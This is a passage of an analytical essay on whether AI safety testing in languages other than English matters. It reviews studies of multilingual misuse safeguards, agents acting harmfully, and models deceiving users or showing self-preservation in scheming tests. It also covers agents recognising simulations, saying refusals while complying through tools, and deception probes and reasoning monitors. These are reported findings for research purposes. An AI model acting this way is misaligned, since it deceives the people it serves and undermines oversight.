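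At least two of the groups would have to work in English, because any new group, whatever its language, will think of something that others missed. If a second English-speaking group added ten harms that are absent from the literature, 11 from the Hindi group would be little evidence that working in English makes the field miss harms, but 30 would be strong evidence. To separate the effect of language from that of place, the study should include English speakers in Lagos and Delhi as well as London. If they listed the same missing harms as their Hausa- and Hindi-speaking neighbours, the field would need people from more countries, but they could work in English.

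It would be difficult to keep the coders blind to where each item came from. Anyone who reads about *jeonse* will guess Korea, but translating it as "housing fraud" removes the local detail. The coders could judge each item twice, first in general terms and then with the detail restored. An item that looked familiar only in general terms would be a local form of a known problem, while one that looked unfamiliar both times would be evidence of real narrowing.

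Singapore's first challenge already had most of what this would take, including experts from nine countries and workshops before the tests began. The organisers would mainly have had to collect the experts' lists before showing them any categories and invite a few groups from English-speaking countries.

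## Whether language coverage matters for catastrophic risk

Caste stereotypes and rental fraud do harm, but they don't threaten millions of lives at once. Someone could therefore accept all the evidence so far and still object that language coverage affects fairness and product quality but has little to do with the most serious risks. Unlike the argument that time is too short for work in other languages, this objection would apply even if researchers had decades.

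How much language coverage matters depends on the risk. In catastrophic misuse, a person gets a model's help to build a weapon or attack critical computer systems, so the safeguards have to work in whatever language that person uses. In misalignment, the model pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Those goals need not depend on language, but researchers look for them mostly in English, whether by talking to the model, reading what it writes or measuring its internal activity.

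### What the leading developers say about their own tests

Some of the best support for wider language coverage comes from the companies that build the models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) acknowledges that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers and for advanced cyberattacks are "especially concentrated in English". The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit, and its publication *The AI Security Landscape* lists six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

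The Forum gives two reasons for concern. Safeguards may be weaker outside English, and some people who want to misuse a model work in other languages. English-only tests may also understate what a model can do, because some technical knowledge exists mainly in the literature and communities of other languages.

The Forum's evidence on safeguards comes from general safety tests, not from tests involving weapons or cyberattacks. It cites Zhang and colleagues, who found mixed results, with some models failing most often in English. The Forum says it is unclear whether the weakness lies in the model or in the filters around it, and it wants developers to test the two separately.

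Some leading models show no gap between English and other languages on ordinary harms. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores in English and across a set of four languages that included English, though harder prompts might reveal a difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across the whole set. English made up a quarter of the set, so the model's average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49.

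The concern about knowledge has some indirect support. GPT-5.5, for instance, did better on Romanou and colleagues' exam questions in the original languages than in English translation. If the same were true of dangerous knowledge, testing only in English would miss some of it. But many of the questions depend on local facts, while chemistry is the same everywhere and much of its literature is in English. The effect may therefore be much smaller for the subjects that worry the Forum.

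Testing for these dangers in more languages also raises problems that testing for insults doesn't. The test questions can contain hazardous information, which every additional translator or translation service could leak. Export-control laws may restrict who can read the material. Few people have both the subject expertise and the native fluency that testers need. The Forum therefore recommends choosing languages according to risk and covering them in tiers.

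The Forum says developers increasingly keep such tests private, so outsiders can't tell how many companies run them in other languages. The Forum's brief contains no results from its members' own tests.

Governments and international bodies have also taken up the subject. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* presents the institutes' joint work as important for national security, citing cybersecurity and chemical and biological capabilities. But none of the five categories of translated prompts in their chatbot test was devoted to chemical or biological weapons. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognise the need for tests in under-represented languages, a need that the Seoul commitments of 2024 did not make prominent.

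The Forum also says that the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes multilingual safety as an underdeveloped area of research, and that the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities identifies it as a shared international priority. These statements show that the subject has official recognition, but the Forum's summaries of them don't indicate how much of the catastrophic risk depends on language.

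### Why uplift needs a baseline in each language

For the gravest misuse, the Forum thinks uplift matters more than whether a model breaks its own rules. A model provides uplift if it lets a person do more than they could have done without it. If a model complied with a dangerous request in Yoruba but gave a useless answer, a test of refusals would record a failure even though the model had provided no uplift.

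To measure uplift, researchers compare people who have the model with similar people who don't:

uplift = success with the model − success without it

The second term, the baseline, depends on people's existing expertise, time, tools and reference material, some of which vary by language. An invented example shows how reusing the English baseline can go wrong. The percentages are the share of a harmless practice task that beginners complete.

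| Test | Without the model | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Another language, English baseline | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Another language, its own baseline | 15% | 45% | 30 points |

The proper baseline for the other language is what people can find by searching in that language. They find so little that the model helps them three times as much as it helps people working in English. Using the English baseline makes the model seem less helpful in the other language than in English.

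Speakers of the other language get a larger uplift from the model, but in the example they still end up slightly less capable than English speakers. The model does more to increase the number of people who can reach a given level of capability, though, and a government that had relied on the scarcity of material in its own language would lose that protection.

Free translation software could remove much of the difference. If it let people search English sources and raised their success rate without the model from 15 to 35 per cent, the uplift would fall from 30 percentage points to 10. A fair baseline should therefore include translation tools. It should also reflect local conditions because, as the Forum points out, the same answer may help an attacker more in a country with weaker controls on dangerous materials.

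The Forum still lists baselines for each language as future work. No published study seems to have measured a model's uplift for dangerous tasks in several languages, so nobody outside the companies can say whether the differences between languages are large or trivial.

### Agents that act in several languages

Because agents take actions, they are closer than chatbots to what people fear from advanced AI. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models 108 workplace requests to do something plainly wrong, such as exclude job applicants because of their sex. The models had 21 ordinary office tools, and the researchers recorded both what the models wrote and what they did with the tools.

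When instructed to weigh ethics, 14 of the 30 models acted harmfully more often in Hindi than in English, four did so less often and 12 did so equally often. The results for Portuguese were similar. With neutral instructions, the rate of harmful actions was higher in Hindi and Spanish than in English, although the Hindi result depended on which scenarios the researchers included. The most extreme case was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that, under the ethical instructions, carried out 1 per cent of the harmful requests in English and 40 per cent in Hindi.

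A model translated the requests from Portuguese, and no bilingual reviewers systematically checked the translations, so poor translations may account for some of the differences. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports a difference in the same direction. Ten models used a search tool for 47 per cent of harmful requests in English and 67 per cent in other languages, though searching isn't itself harmful.

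Bonás and colleagues also found that models sometimes refused or objected in words while carrying out the request. This happened in about 9 per cent of cases where a model made substantive use of a tool. The figure is rough, because a Portuguese-speaking author who checked a small sample agreed with only two thirds of the judge's labels for this behaviour. Still, a monitor that reads only the final message would miss these cases in any language.

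The safety institutes' joint test of agents, for which Kenya wrote ten tasks, found less of a pattern. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the test, found that the larger agent behaved acceptably in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14 to 35 per cent. Overall, the agents did slightly better in English, but only because the larger one did. Each language had 156 tasks, run once, so a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

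These rates also measure competence as well as safety. On some harmless tasks, an agent failed if it couldn't use the tools, sometimes because they were mistranslated. The two model judges disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks. Disagreement was most frequent in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the judges would be least able to detect worse behaviour in those languages.

In English, the agents seemed to realise at least seven times that they were in a simulation, but Seah and colleagues did not count how often this happened in other languages. Such awareness matters for misalignment because a misaligned model could behave well whenever it recognised a test. If it recognised tests more easily in English, English results would make it look safer than it was.

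All these experiments concern agents that obey a harmful request, follow a planted instruction or make a careless mistake. They don't cover agents that secretly work against their users, which would be a different problem.

### Tests of deception and scheming

Scheming means pretending to be aligned while covertly pursuing other aims. In *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from China, for scheming in six languages. They used Petri, an open-source program in which one language model draws the tested model into long conversations and invented situations, and another scores its behaviour from 1 to 10.

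| Language | Deceiving the user | Self-preservation | Average of five behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| English | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 2.7 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Portuguese | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Vietnamese | 2.6 | 4.4 | 3.2 |

The other three behaviours were emotional manipulation, self-serving bias and encouraging a user's delusions. Scores averaged 34 per cent higher in the last four languages than in Chinese and English, which Truong and colleagues believe make up most of the model's training text.

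That headline figure is fragile. Without the self-preservation scores, the difference shrinks to about 18 per cent, and the pattern of those scores is consistent with as few as five conversations per language. The researchers also left out conversations that scored 1 for a behaviour in every language, which makes the percentage gap larger than it would be across all conversations. English and Spanish had the same score for deceiving the user, the behaviour closest to scheming.

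Truong and colleagues report that the gap is statistically significant, but their test treated each score for each behaviour as a separate observation. If each language counts only once, chance alone would give the two best-supported languages the lowest averages one time in 15. The single judge may also be stricter in some languages, and the model leading the conversations may push harder in some. The study justifies a larger test, but it is weak evidence that models scheme more in languages they know less well. None of the six languages has as little text available as Hausa.

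In a wargame described in *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026), Llama 4 acted more coercively in Turkish than in English, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 acted less coercively, and GPT-4o showed no clear difference. The samples were small, but the direction of the effect seemed to depend on the model, which makes a simple rule about how language affects coercion less likely.

Researchers can also look for deception inside a model by training a probe, a simple program that learns to tell lies from honest answers using the model's internal activity. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on lies in English perfectly detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The result held when the researchers made the honest and lying prompts equally long, so the probe wasn't just detecting longer prompts.

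This is the best evidence for the sceptics, because it suggests that models represent lying in much the same way whatever the language. But all four languages have plenty of text, and the researchers prompted the models to lie. A model that lies without being prompted to may represent lying differently. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that different kinds of deception may need different probes, but it tested only English and calls other languages an open question.

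None of these studies tested whether a leading commercial model schemes more in one language than another, or whether a probe trained in English can detect unprompted deception in a low-resource language.

### Reading a model's reasoning in another language

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) explains that developers want to monitor this text because they can't easily see what happens inside a model, and its written reasoning may reveal deception or an unintended goal. Monitoring works only if the reasoning influences the answer and the monitor can understand it.

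Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, tested the influence of reasoning in eight languages. They let four small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then replaced one word of the written reasoning with its opposite and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell:

drop = log(probability before) − log(probability after)

The researchers counted an answer as affected if the drop was more than one percentage point. On questions that mainly required knowledge, the change affected 4 per cent of answers in English and 35 per cent in Yoruba. The researchers explain this by saying that a model can often recall the answer in English and ignore the mistake, but can recall less in Yoruba and has to follow its reasoning. On questions that required mathematics or logic, the share of affected answers also rose in languages with less text, but only about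 half as steeply. The average drop on these questions showed no clear trend.

This result favours the sceptics. If a model depends more on its written reasoning in Yoruba, a monitor should be able to learn more from that reasoning about how the model reached its answer. Resck and colleagues point out that tests run only in English would then err on the side of caution, which is unusual. But the models produced usable reasoning and answers for only 35 per cent of the Yoruba questions, compared with 97 per cent of the English ones. Even when written reasoning determines the answer, it can also leave out what influenced the reasoning itself.

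Models often don't reason in the user's language, even when told to. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) told eight open models to think in the language of the question. When the questions were in Bengali or Yoruba, at most a fifth of the reasoning sentences were in that language, and the models usually fell back on English. This helps developers whose monitors work in English, but it doesn't help a Yoruba speaker who wants to check the reasoning.

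The models tended to be less accurate when made to reason in the user's language. One model's score on general-knowledge questions in Yoruba fell from 42 to 20 per cent. Zhao and colleagues also swapped the reasoning between languages on school mathematics problems. One model's accuracy in Chinese fell to 40 per cent when it had to use its Telugu reasoning, and its accuracy in Telugu rose to 87 per cent when it used its Chinese reasoning. A monitor reading the Telugu reasoning would have had to distinguish deception from ordinary confusion.

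Neither study measured how often a monitor reading the reasoning caught a model that was hiding something. Both used open models much weaker than today's best, and Zhao and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their written reasoning.

### What would change each side's mind

For misuse, the most useful experiment would measure how much a model improves people's performance on harmless practice tasks in several languages, with a proper baseline and translation software for everyone. Developers would separately test the safeguards on dangerous requests. If the improvement were similar across languages and the safeguards held, advocates of wider coverage should accept that occasional checks outside English are enough for this risk. If a model that looked safe in English gave much more help in Hindi or Russian, sceptics should treat language coverage as part of basic security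 testing, whatever they think about fairness.

To check whether misalignment varies by language, researchers could run the same scheming tests on leading models in ten languages, many times each, with native speakers checking the judges' ratings. They should also include several rewordings in English, because a gap between English and Swahili means little unless it is larger than the gap between two English wordings. If it isn't, the English tests are probably a fair sample of how the model behaves.

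The case that language coverage matters for catastrophic risk would be stronger if a leading model passed a scheming test in English but repeatedly failed the same test in another language. The model might have the misaligned goal in both languages, but testing in English would have missed it. Finding that a probe caught nearly every lie in English but few in Khmer would be similar evidence. But if probes trained on English still detected unprompted lies in languages with little text, that would be strong evidence for relying on English.

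Translating an existing scheming test costs much less than designing a new one, and the main expense would be paying people to check the translations and scores. Even someone who thinks language probably doesn't affect misalignment could reasonably pay for this before relying on English results to release a very capable model worldwide.

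## What the use of English costs researchers, and what research goes unread

Checking a scheming test in Swahili takes someone who knows both Swahili and the research. The field's reliance on English makes such people harder to find, because anyone who didn't grow up speaking English has to work harder to take part. Useful findings can also go unread if they are written up only in a language the field's researchers don't read. Either problem can occur without the other. A researcher in Osaka may spend weeks putting a paper into English and find a wide audience, while a colleague's finding, written up quickly in Japanese, may never be seen abroad.

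### The extra work

The best measurements come from environmental science. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, surveyed 908 researchers from eight countries who had published at least one first-author paper in English. They reported how long they had taken to read, write and present their most recent work in English. Non-native speakers also estimated how long the same tasks would have taken in their first language.

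The table groups non-native speakers by their country's average level of English. Bolivia, Spain and Ukraine count as moderate, and Bangladesh, Japan and Nepal as low. The figures for reading, writing and rejection are for researchers with only one English-language paper.

| Measure | Moderate-English countries | Low-English countries | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper | 47% | 91% | – |
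| Extra time to write a paper | 51% | 30% | – |
| Extra time to prepare a talk | 94% | 38% | – |
| Has had a paper rejected because of its English | 38% | 36% | 14% |
| Often or always asked to improve the English when revising | 43% | 43% | 3% |

A paper that a native English speaker reads in an hour would take a beginning researcher from Japan or Nepal nearly two. Amano and colleagues calculate that reading alone can take a doctoral student up to 19 extra working days a year. The non-native speakers thought they would have read and written faster in their own languages than native speakers did in English. This suggests that English causes the delay, although people may underestimate how long a task they haven't done would take.

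English also keeps researchers away from conferences. About 30 per cent of early-career researchers from Japan and Spain said they often or always skipped English-language conferences because they lacked confidence in the language, and about half avoided giving talks. Leslie (2025), in *AI’s Talent for Translation Lowers Language Barriers*, describes how the survey's lead author, Tatsuya Amano, began travelling to international conferences after finishing his doctorate in Tokyo and found that he couldn't talk to many of the other people there.

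The survey probably understates the burden of working in English, because it left out everyone who had given up before publishing in English. This may also explain why researchers from countries with low English proficiency needed less extra time to write papers and prepare talks than those from countries with moderate proficiency. Amano and colleagues suggest that in the poorer countries, perhaps only people who could afford schooling in English become researchers. The rejection figures are less certain, since they rely on researchers' own accounts, and editors who complained about the English may also have disliked the study.

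They warn that the numbers may not apply to other disciplines. The burden of reading in English probably exists in some form in AI safety too, since newcomers have to read a large and fast-growing literature in English. The burden of writing in English has probably fallen since the survey, which was run in 2021, before ChatGPT, when few respondents used machine translation. Nobody seems to have run a similar survey of safety researchers.

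### What reviewers make of the writing

For rejections, there is evidence from closer to AI safety. Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, analysed 76,453 reviews of 20,827 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, from 2018 to 2024. They trained models to count the sentences in each review that criticised or praised the writing, then related those counts to where the authors worked. In simplified form:

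criticism of writing = α + β × (share of authors in countries where English is less widely spoken) + γ × (the reviewer's other judgements) + error

The baseline is α. The main number is β, which measures how much criticism of the writing rises with the share of authors from countries where English is less widely spoken, when the reviewer's other judgements of the paper are the same. A country counted as one of these if American universities would normally ask its applicants for an English test.

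Lepp and Smith found significant bias against authors from these countries. Their regression alone can't separate prejudice from accurate criticism, because papers from these countries may contain more mistakes. If mistakes were the whole explanation, the gap should have narrowed considerably after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, as authors began to correct their English with AI, but it changed only slightly. This is some evidence that mistakes don't explain the whole gap, though many authors may not have used ChatGPT.

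Interviews with 14 ICLR participants offer an explanation. Reviewers described associating certain features of writing with certain language backgrounds, and those backgrounds with the quality of the science. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but the writing can still suggest an author's language background. Reviewers said they now treat ChatGPT's style as another clue to where authors come from, and authors said they try to remove it. This is close to what Fricker means by testimonial injustice. Fourteen interviews can show that it happens, but not how often.

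A researcher who also studies a language other than English may face a second bias. In most of the unfair criticism that Barkhordar and colleagues found in NLP reviews, reviewers demanded results in more languages. But in the 73 unfairly critical passages the team analysed by hand, reviewers played down a paper's importance in 16 per cent, questioned the choice of language in 12 per cent and treated English results as the necessary standard in 9 per cent. One reviewer asked why a study of compound words covered only Sanskrit.

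Such reviews may push papers towards workshops, the smaller and less prestigious meetings attached to conferences. Yong and colleagues found that 25 per cent of safety papers on a single language other than English appeared in workshops, compared with 17 per cent of English-only papers and 19 per cent of papers on several languages. They suggest that these papers may face higher barriers at the main conferences, or that workshops may be better at fostering new areas of research.

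The difference is too small to support much of a theory. Only 49 papers in the survey studied a language other than English, so the eight-point gap amounts to fewer than four papers. The gap also concerns the language a paper studies, and many English-only papers must have authors whose first language isn't English. Submission records would be more useful because they would show whether the main conferences had rejected the workshop papers first.

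### The preprint servers

Since 11 February 2026, arXiv, the website where most computer scientists post papers before peer review, has required a full English version of every submission. Previously, an English abstract was enough. According to Physics Today (2026), the main reasons are that the site's 300 or so volunteer moderators can't judge papers in languages they don't read, and that papers in English reach more people. A surge in submissions, partly from AI-written papers, and the arrival of adequate free translation software prompted the change. When he was a moderator, Ralph Wijers, who chairs the site's editorial advisory council, spent about 30 seconds on each paper.

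Authors may use machine translation, but Wijers tells them to check the result. According to Slashdot's summary of a report in Nature, he considers AI translation "good but not good enough".

The announcement drew more than 45 hostile comments within weeks, a record for the site, many of them from French mathematicians. Critics said the rule treated other languages as second-class and raised another barrier to taking part, and several offered to moderate papers in their own languages. Others asked why the moderators couldn't run the software themselves. Licia Verde, chair of the science advisory council, answered that authors should keep control over how their work appears in English.

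This answer works well for authors who read English well, because they know the work and can catch errors that a moderator would miss, but it works poorly for those who don't. Authors also have more to lose now than they did then. CERN Courier (2026) reports that they risk a year's suspension if a paper contains clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references or a stray comment from the model. A careful author with weak English can spot those signs, but not a subtle change of meaning.

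The rule probably has little direct effect on AI safety. About 1 per cent of arXiv's submissions, or roughly 240 papers a month across all subjects, were not in English, and most technical safety researchers who use the site presumably wrote in English already. Wijers expects to revisit the policy in a couple of years, and thinks the site may be able to translate papers on demand in five years or so.

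SSRN, a similar server used mainly by social scientists and lawyers, has a stricter rule than arXiv. According to its help page, *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?*, since 1 December 2025 it has refused papers in languages other than English, even if they have an English title and abstract. SSRN attributes the change to a sustained rise in submissions and problems with research integrity. This may affect AI governance more than arXiv's rule affects technical work, because legal and policy research depends more on local institutions and its authors have better reasons to write for local readers. For example, a Brazilian lawyer can no longer post a Portuguese paper on automated welfare decisions on SSRN, although she can still post an English translation.

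### Forums and AI-written text

Much discussion of AI safety takes place on forums rather than in journals, and the forums' new rules on AI-written text affect people who use AI to improve their English. LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish, now requires authors to put any text that a model wrote or "substantially" edited into a labelled block. Light corrections are exempt. A footnote on "substantially" reads, "We'll know it when we see it." The site automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI-text detector.

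LessWrong's moderators reasonably want readers to be able to assume that a person believes each sentence, and they point out that a model's edits often change the meaning without the author noticing. Non-native speakers are especially vulnerable to this. In *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?*, a user describes asking a model to check the grammar of a comment, which the site then removed as AI-generated. The user tended to accept a model's changes if the meaning looked right, assuming the model knew English better, and had started putting non-native quirks back in to avoid suspicion.

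It is hard to choose between the two styles because readers may object to either. In the replies, a professional editor said that model-polished prose put them off much more than slightly broken English. But another commenter doubted that anyone fully resists the reflex to take broken English as a sign of less intelligent thought.

That incident took place under an earlier policy, and the current one would allow a light check. But someone who accepts every suggestion may not notice when light editing becomes heavy. Newcomers also get less leeway. When an established user described dictating posts and having a model tidy them, the moderators replied that the posts were fine, and one offered to consider exemptions for authors who asked in advance. The same moderator said he didn't trust the many new users who arrive each day to judge their own work. The LessWrong page with the forum's original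 policy says that first-time writers may not use any AI-generated text.

The EA Forum is more lenient. Its policy recommends that non-native speakers use a model to correct their grammar, and allows a complete redraft by a model if the author discloses it. But since July 2026, the site has automatically labelled posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, using a detector that analyses only the text. A post that someone carefully wrote in Hausa and translated with a model might get the same label as one written without any human thought. The author can explain this at the top of the post or dispute the label, but some readers say they skip posts that a model wrote.

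Detectors could also be wrong more often about non-native writers. ASM's *Linguistic Bias and the Science Lost in Translation* warns that detectors may unfairly flag multilingual authors because the tools rely on statistics about vocabulary and word choice. The EA Forum's moderators found theirs "remarkably accurate", but neither forum's policy gives separate error rates for non-native writers. An easy check would be to run the detector on posts that non-native speakers wrote without AI.

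Conferences can be more permissive. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR allowed authors to polish their text with AI, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025). The detection company Pangram estimated that AI had written 21 per cent of that meeting's reviews entirely. It is an open question whether AI reviewers penalise unidiomatic English less than human reviewers do.

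### Findings that English readers missed

The clearest documented case of an overlooked finding comes from public health. Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland (2016) recount in *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science* that the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency at first missed Chinese researchers' reports that avian flu was infecting pigs, because the papers had appeared in Chinese-language journals. The finding mattered because pigs can also catch human flu, which gives the viruses a chance to mix.

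The same article estimated how much research English readers could be missing. A search of Google Scholar in 16 languages found 75,513 documents from 2014 on biodiversity conservation, and 35.6 per cent were not in English. About half of a sample of the Spanish documents had neither a title nor an abstract in English, so an English search wouldn't have found them. The count is broad, since Google Scholar includes reports that haven't been peer-reviewed, and it doesn't show how many of the documents contained anything new.

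A later study, *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* (Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues, 2021), screened 419,679 peer-reviewed papers in 16 languages other than English for tests of whether conservation measures work. It found 1,234 such studies, compared with 4,412 already collected in English. Adding them to the English studies increased the area covered by 25 per cent, counted in two-degree grid squares, and the number of species covered by 32 per cent for birds, 9 per cent for mammals and 5 per cent for amphibians.

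These studies tended to have weaker designs. In 10 of the 16 languages, researchers were significantly more likely than those publishing in English to use less reliable methods, such as measuring only after an intervention. Only about one paper in 340 qualified, so finding them took a lot of reading. But a weak study of a species nobody else has studied may still be the best evidence available.

Research published in English also fails to reach some people who work in other languages. When Amano and colleagues surveyed the directors of protected areas in Spain for the 2016 article, 13 of the 24 who replied said that language stopped them from using scientific papers. An official drafting AI rules in Vietnamese or Amharic could easily have the same trouble with safety research.

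### Safety research in Chinese and other languages

Nobody seems to have documented a comparable case of overlooked research in AI safety. Technical safety research is less prone to such oversights than conservation research. A field study of frogs in one Chinese valley is hard to replace, but researchers in Beijing and Berkeley can test the same open model, so someone may rediscover a result that English readers overlooked. Computer scientists also have strong reasons to publish in English. Lepp and Smith note that the 100 top-ranked computer science publications all appear only in English. Chinese organisations already contribute to many safety articles in English, so much of their research is readable abroad.

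Standards, regulations and accounts of incidents are more likely to appear only in the local language. In February 2024, for example, TC260, the committee responsible for China's cybersecurity standards, issued requirements for generative AI services. Providers must test that their models refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions they should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those they should answer. The second requirement is a large country's numerical limit on over-refusal, so it is relevant to anyone studying the subject.

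English speakers can read this standard because the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University in Washington, translated it. English versions of the title translate *anquan* as either "safety" or "security". Concordia AI, an organisation based in Beijing, also publishes reports in English on AI safety research, regulation and company practices in China. English readers depend on a few small teams like these to decide what is worth translating.

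Coverage of other languages is patchier. Japan's AI Safety Institute has published its guides to evaluation and red-teaming in both Japanese and English, and several of the Korean tests discussed earlier appeared in English from the start. There seems to be no similar English survey of safety research written in Korean or Russian, so it is hard to say how much there is or whether any of it matters.

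The lack of known misses is therefore only weak evidence that nothing important has gone unread. A search like the 2021 conservation study would provide much better evidence. Native speakers could screen journals, theses and government reports in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Russian for safety findings, then check whether and when the same findings appeared in English. Language models could do the first pass cheaply. If the search found only results that English-speaking researchers already had, reading only English would look safe. If it found results that those researchers had reached years later or not at all, the field would have a strong reason to pay for regular searches.

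### How far machine translation removes these costs

Machine translation probably helps most with reading. In a 2025 test of translation between Chinese and English, described by Slashdot, GPT-5 at a high setting scored nearly 77, compared with 80 for human experts. Most of the 20 models tested scored under 60, but stronger models have come out since. A Chinese doctoral student can now get a usable version of almost any English paper in minutes. Machine translation helps Hausa speakers less, because models still translate low-resource languages less well.

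It also saves authors time and editing fees when they write, but they then have to check a text in a language they may read better than they write, and they risk readers dismissing it as AI-generated. Lepp and Sarin (2024), in *A global AI community requires language-diverse publishing*, object to the English requirement itself, which they think reinforces extraction in the AI industry. A researcher trying to publish this year would still benefit from faster drafting, as long as editors and moderators didn't hold it against them.

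The effect of live translation on conferences is harder to assess. It can help people follow a talk, but they also go to meet collaborators and employers, and no study seems to have tested whether these tools bring in researchers who would otherwise have stayed at home. Repeating the 2021 survey with safety researchers, and asking which tools they use, would show how much of the earlier burden of working in English remains.

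Translation helps only readers who already know that a paper exists. Amano and colleagues reported in 2016 that when Amano searched Google Scholar for the English titles of six peer-reviewed papers he had published in Japanese, four didn't come up, although all six appeared under their Japanese titles. A language model can now turn an English question into Japanese search terms and summarise what it finds, so English speakers no longer need to know Japanese to search in it, but they still need to think of doing so.

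## Proposals for multilingual research and the evidence for them

Better translation software reduces some of these problems without a change in policy, but most other remedies require developers, conferences, funders or governments to change what they do. Peppin and colleagues urge policymakers to support multilingual datasets, transparency and research. Others have made more specific proposals, from an extra column in a table of results to a five-year programme for 3.4 billion people. Researchers have tested some of these proposals but not yet others.

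### Reporting the worst language

The proposals that require the least work change how people report tests they have already run. Yong and colleagues want developers to warn users about any language in which they haven't done safety training. The report on Llama 3, for instance, gives red-teaming results for only eight languages, and other people have since adapted the model to Indonesian, which wasn't one of them.

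They also want developers to publish a model's lowest score in any language alongside its average. To show why, they reuse harmlessness scores for four models that are long out of date. A higher score means a safer model. The last column of the table below gives each model's lowest score across the eight languages in which all four were scored.

| Model | Average | Lowest score | Lowest in the eight shared languages |
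|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.56 | 62.6 (Bengali) | 79.0 (Japanese) |
| PaLM-2 | 82.17 | 70.1 (Japanese) | 70.1 (Japanese) |
| Llama 2 | 77.53 | 63.5 (Hindi) | 63.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 69.32 | 18.4 (Bengali) | 36.8 (Hindi) |

ChatGPT has the highest average score, but PaLM-2 has the highest minimum score. Vicuna averaged 69 but scored 18 in Bengali, so a developer who saw only the average might release it in Bangladesh.

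The same figures show that a model's lowest score can mislead. Llama 2 appears slightly safer than ChatGPT by this measure, but only because it has no score in Arabic or Bengali. In the eight shared languages, ChatGPT's lowest score is well above Llama 2's and above PaLM-2's. A developer could therefore raise its model's lowest score by not testing the language in which the model does worst.

Testing more languages also lowers the worst-language score by chance. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 10 per cent in every language and is tested on 100 prompts in each. The highest measured failure rate will typically be about 15 per cent among ten languages and about 17 per cent among fifty.

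Both problems largely disappear if everyone reports on the same list of languages, gives the number of prompts and marks missing results. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separate results for each language, type of harm and method of attack, along with how often the raters disagreed. This takes almost no extra work once someone has run the tests. The old scores show that separate reporting can change which model looks safest, but no study seems to have checked whether developers who publish such figures go on to improve safety in the languages with poor results.

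### Safety training in twelve European languages

A more direct remedy is safety training in more languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tests this with RefusEU, a dataset covering 12 European languages, including English and Latvian. Language models wrote the harmful requests, the refusals and the harmful answers, and other models filtered them.

The researchers started with two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from which other people had removed the refusal direction. These models would answer most harmful requests. The researchers then retrained them with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of answers. For each pair, it calculates:

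margin = β × [(log p_new(refusal) − log p_old(refusal)) − (log p_new(harmful answer) − log p_old(harmful answer))]

Here p_old is the probability the original model gives to an answer, and p_new is the probability after retraining. The margin grows as the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely. Training increases this margin, while the parameter β controls how close the model must stay to its original behaviour.

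The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer, averaged over the 12 languages.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | – | 59.4 | 67.9 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
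| Meta's released model, for comparison | – | 10.3 | 3.0 |

For the larger model, training in all 12 languages worked much better than training in English alone. The difference was greatest in Slovenian, where 19.8 per cent of answers were harmful after English-only training, compared with 1.5 per cent after training in all 12 languages. The smaller model gave fewer harmful answers after English-only training, which contradicts the paper's claim that using all 12 languages was best for both models.

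Even the result for the larger model doesn't prove that the variety of languages made the difference, because the full dataset contained 12 times as many pairs as the English one. A fair comparison would hold the number of pairs constant. Both models had also been through Meta's safety training before their refusals were removed, so retraining may have restored old behaviour more than it taught anything new. That would make a small amount of English data seem more effective than it would be on a model with no earlier safety training.

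The researchers retrained the smaller model in one language at a time, using the same amount of data for each. English gave the best results, with harmful answers averaging 2.5 per cent across the 12 languages, and Latvian gave the worst, at about 21 per cent. A model retrained only in Latvian answered 35 per cent of harmful English requests, while one retrained only in English answered 6 per cent of the Latvian ones. A developer who can retrain in only one language should probably choose English, which complicates the case against English-only training.

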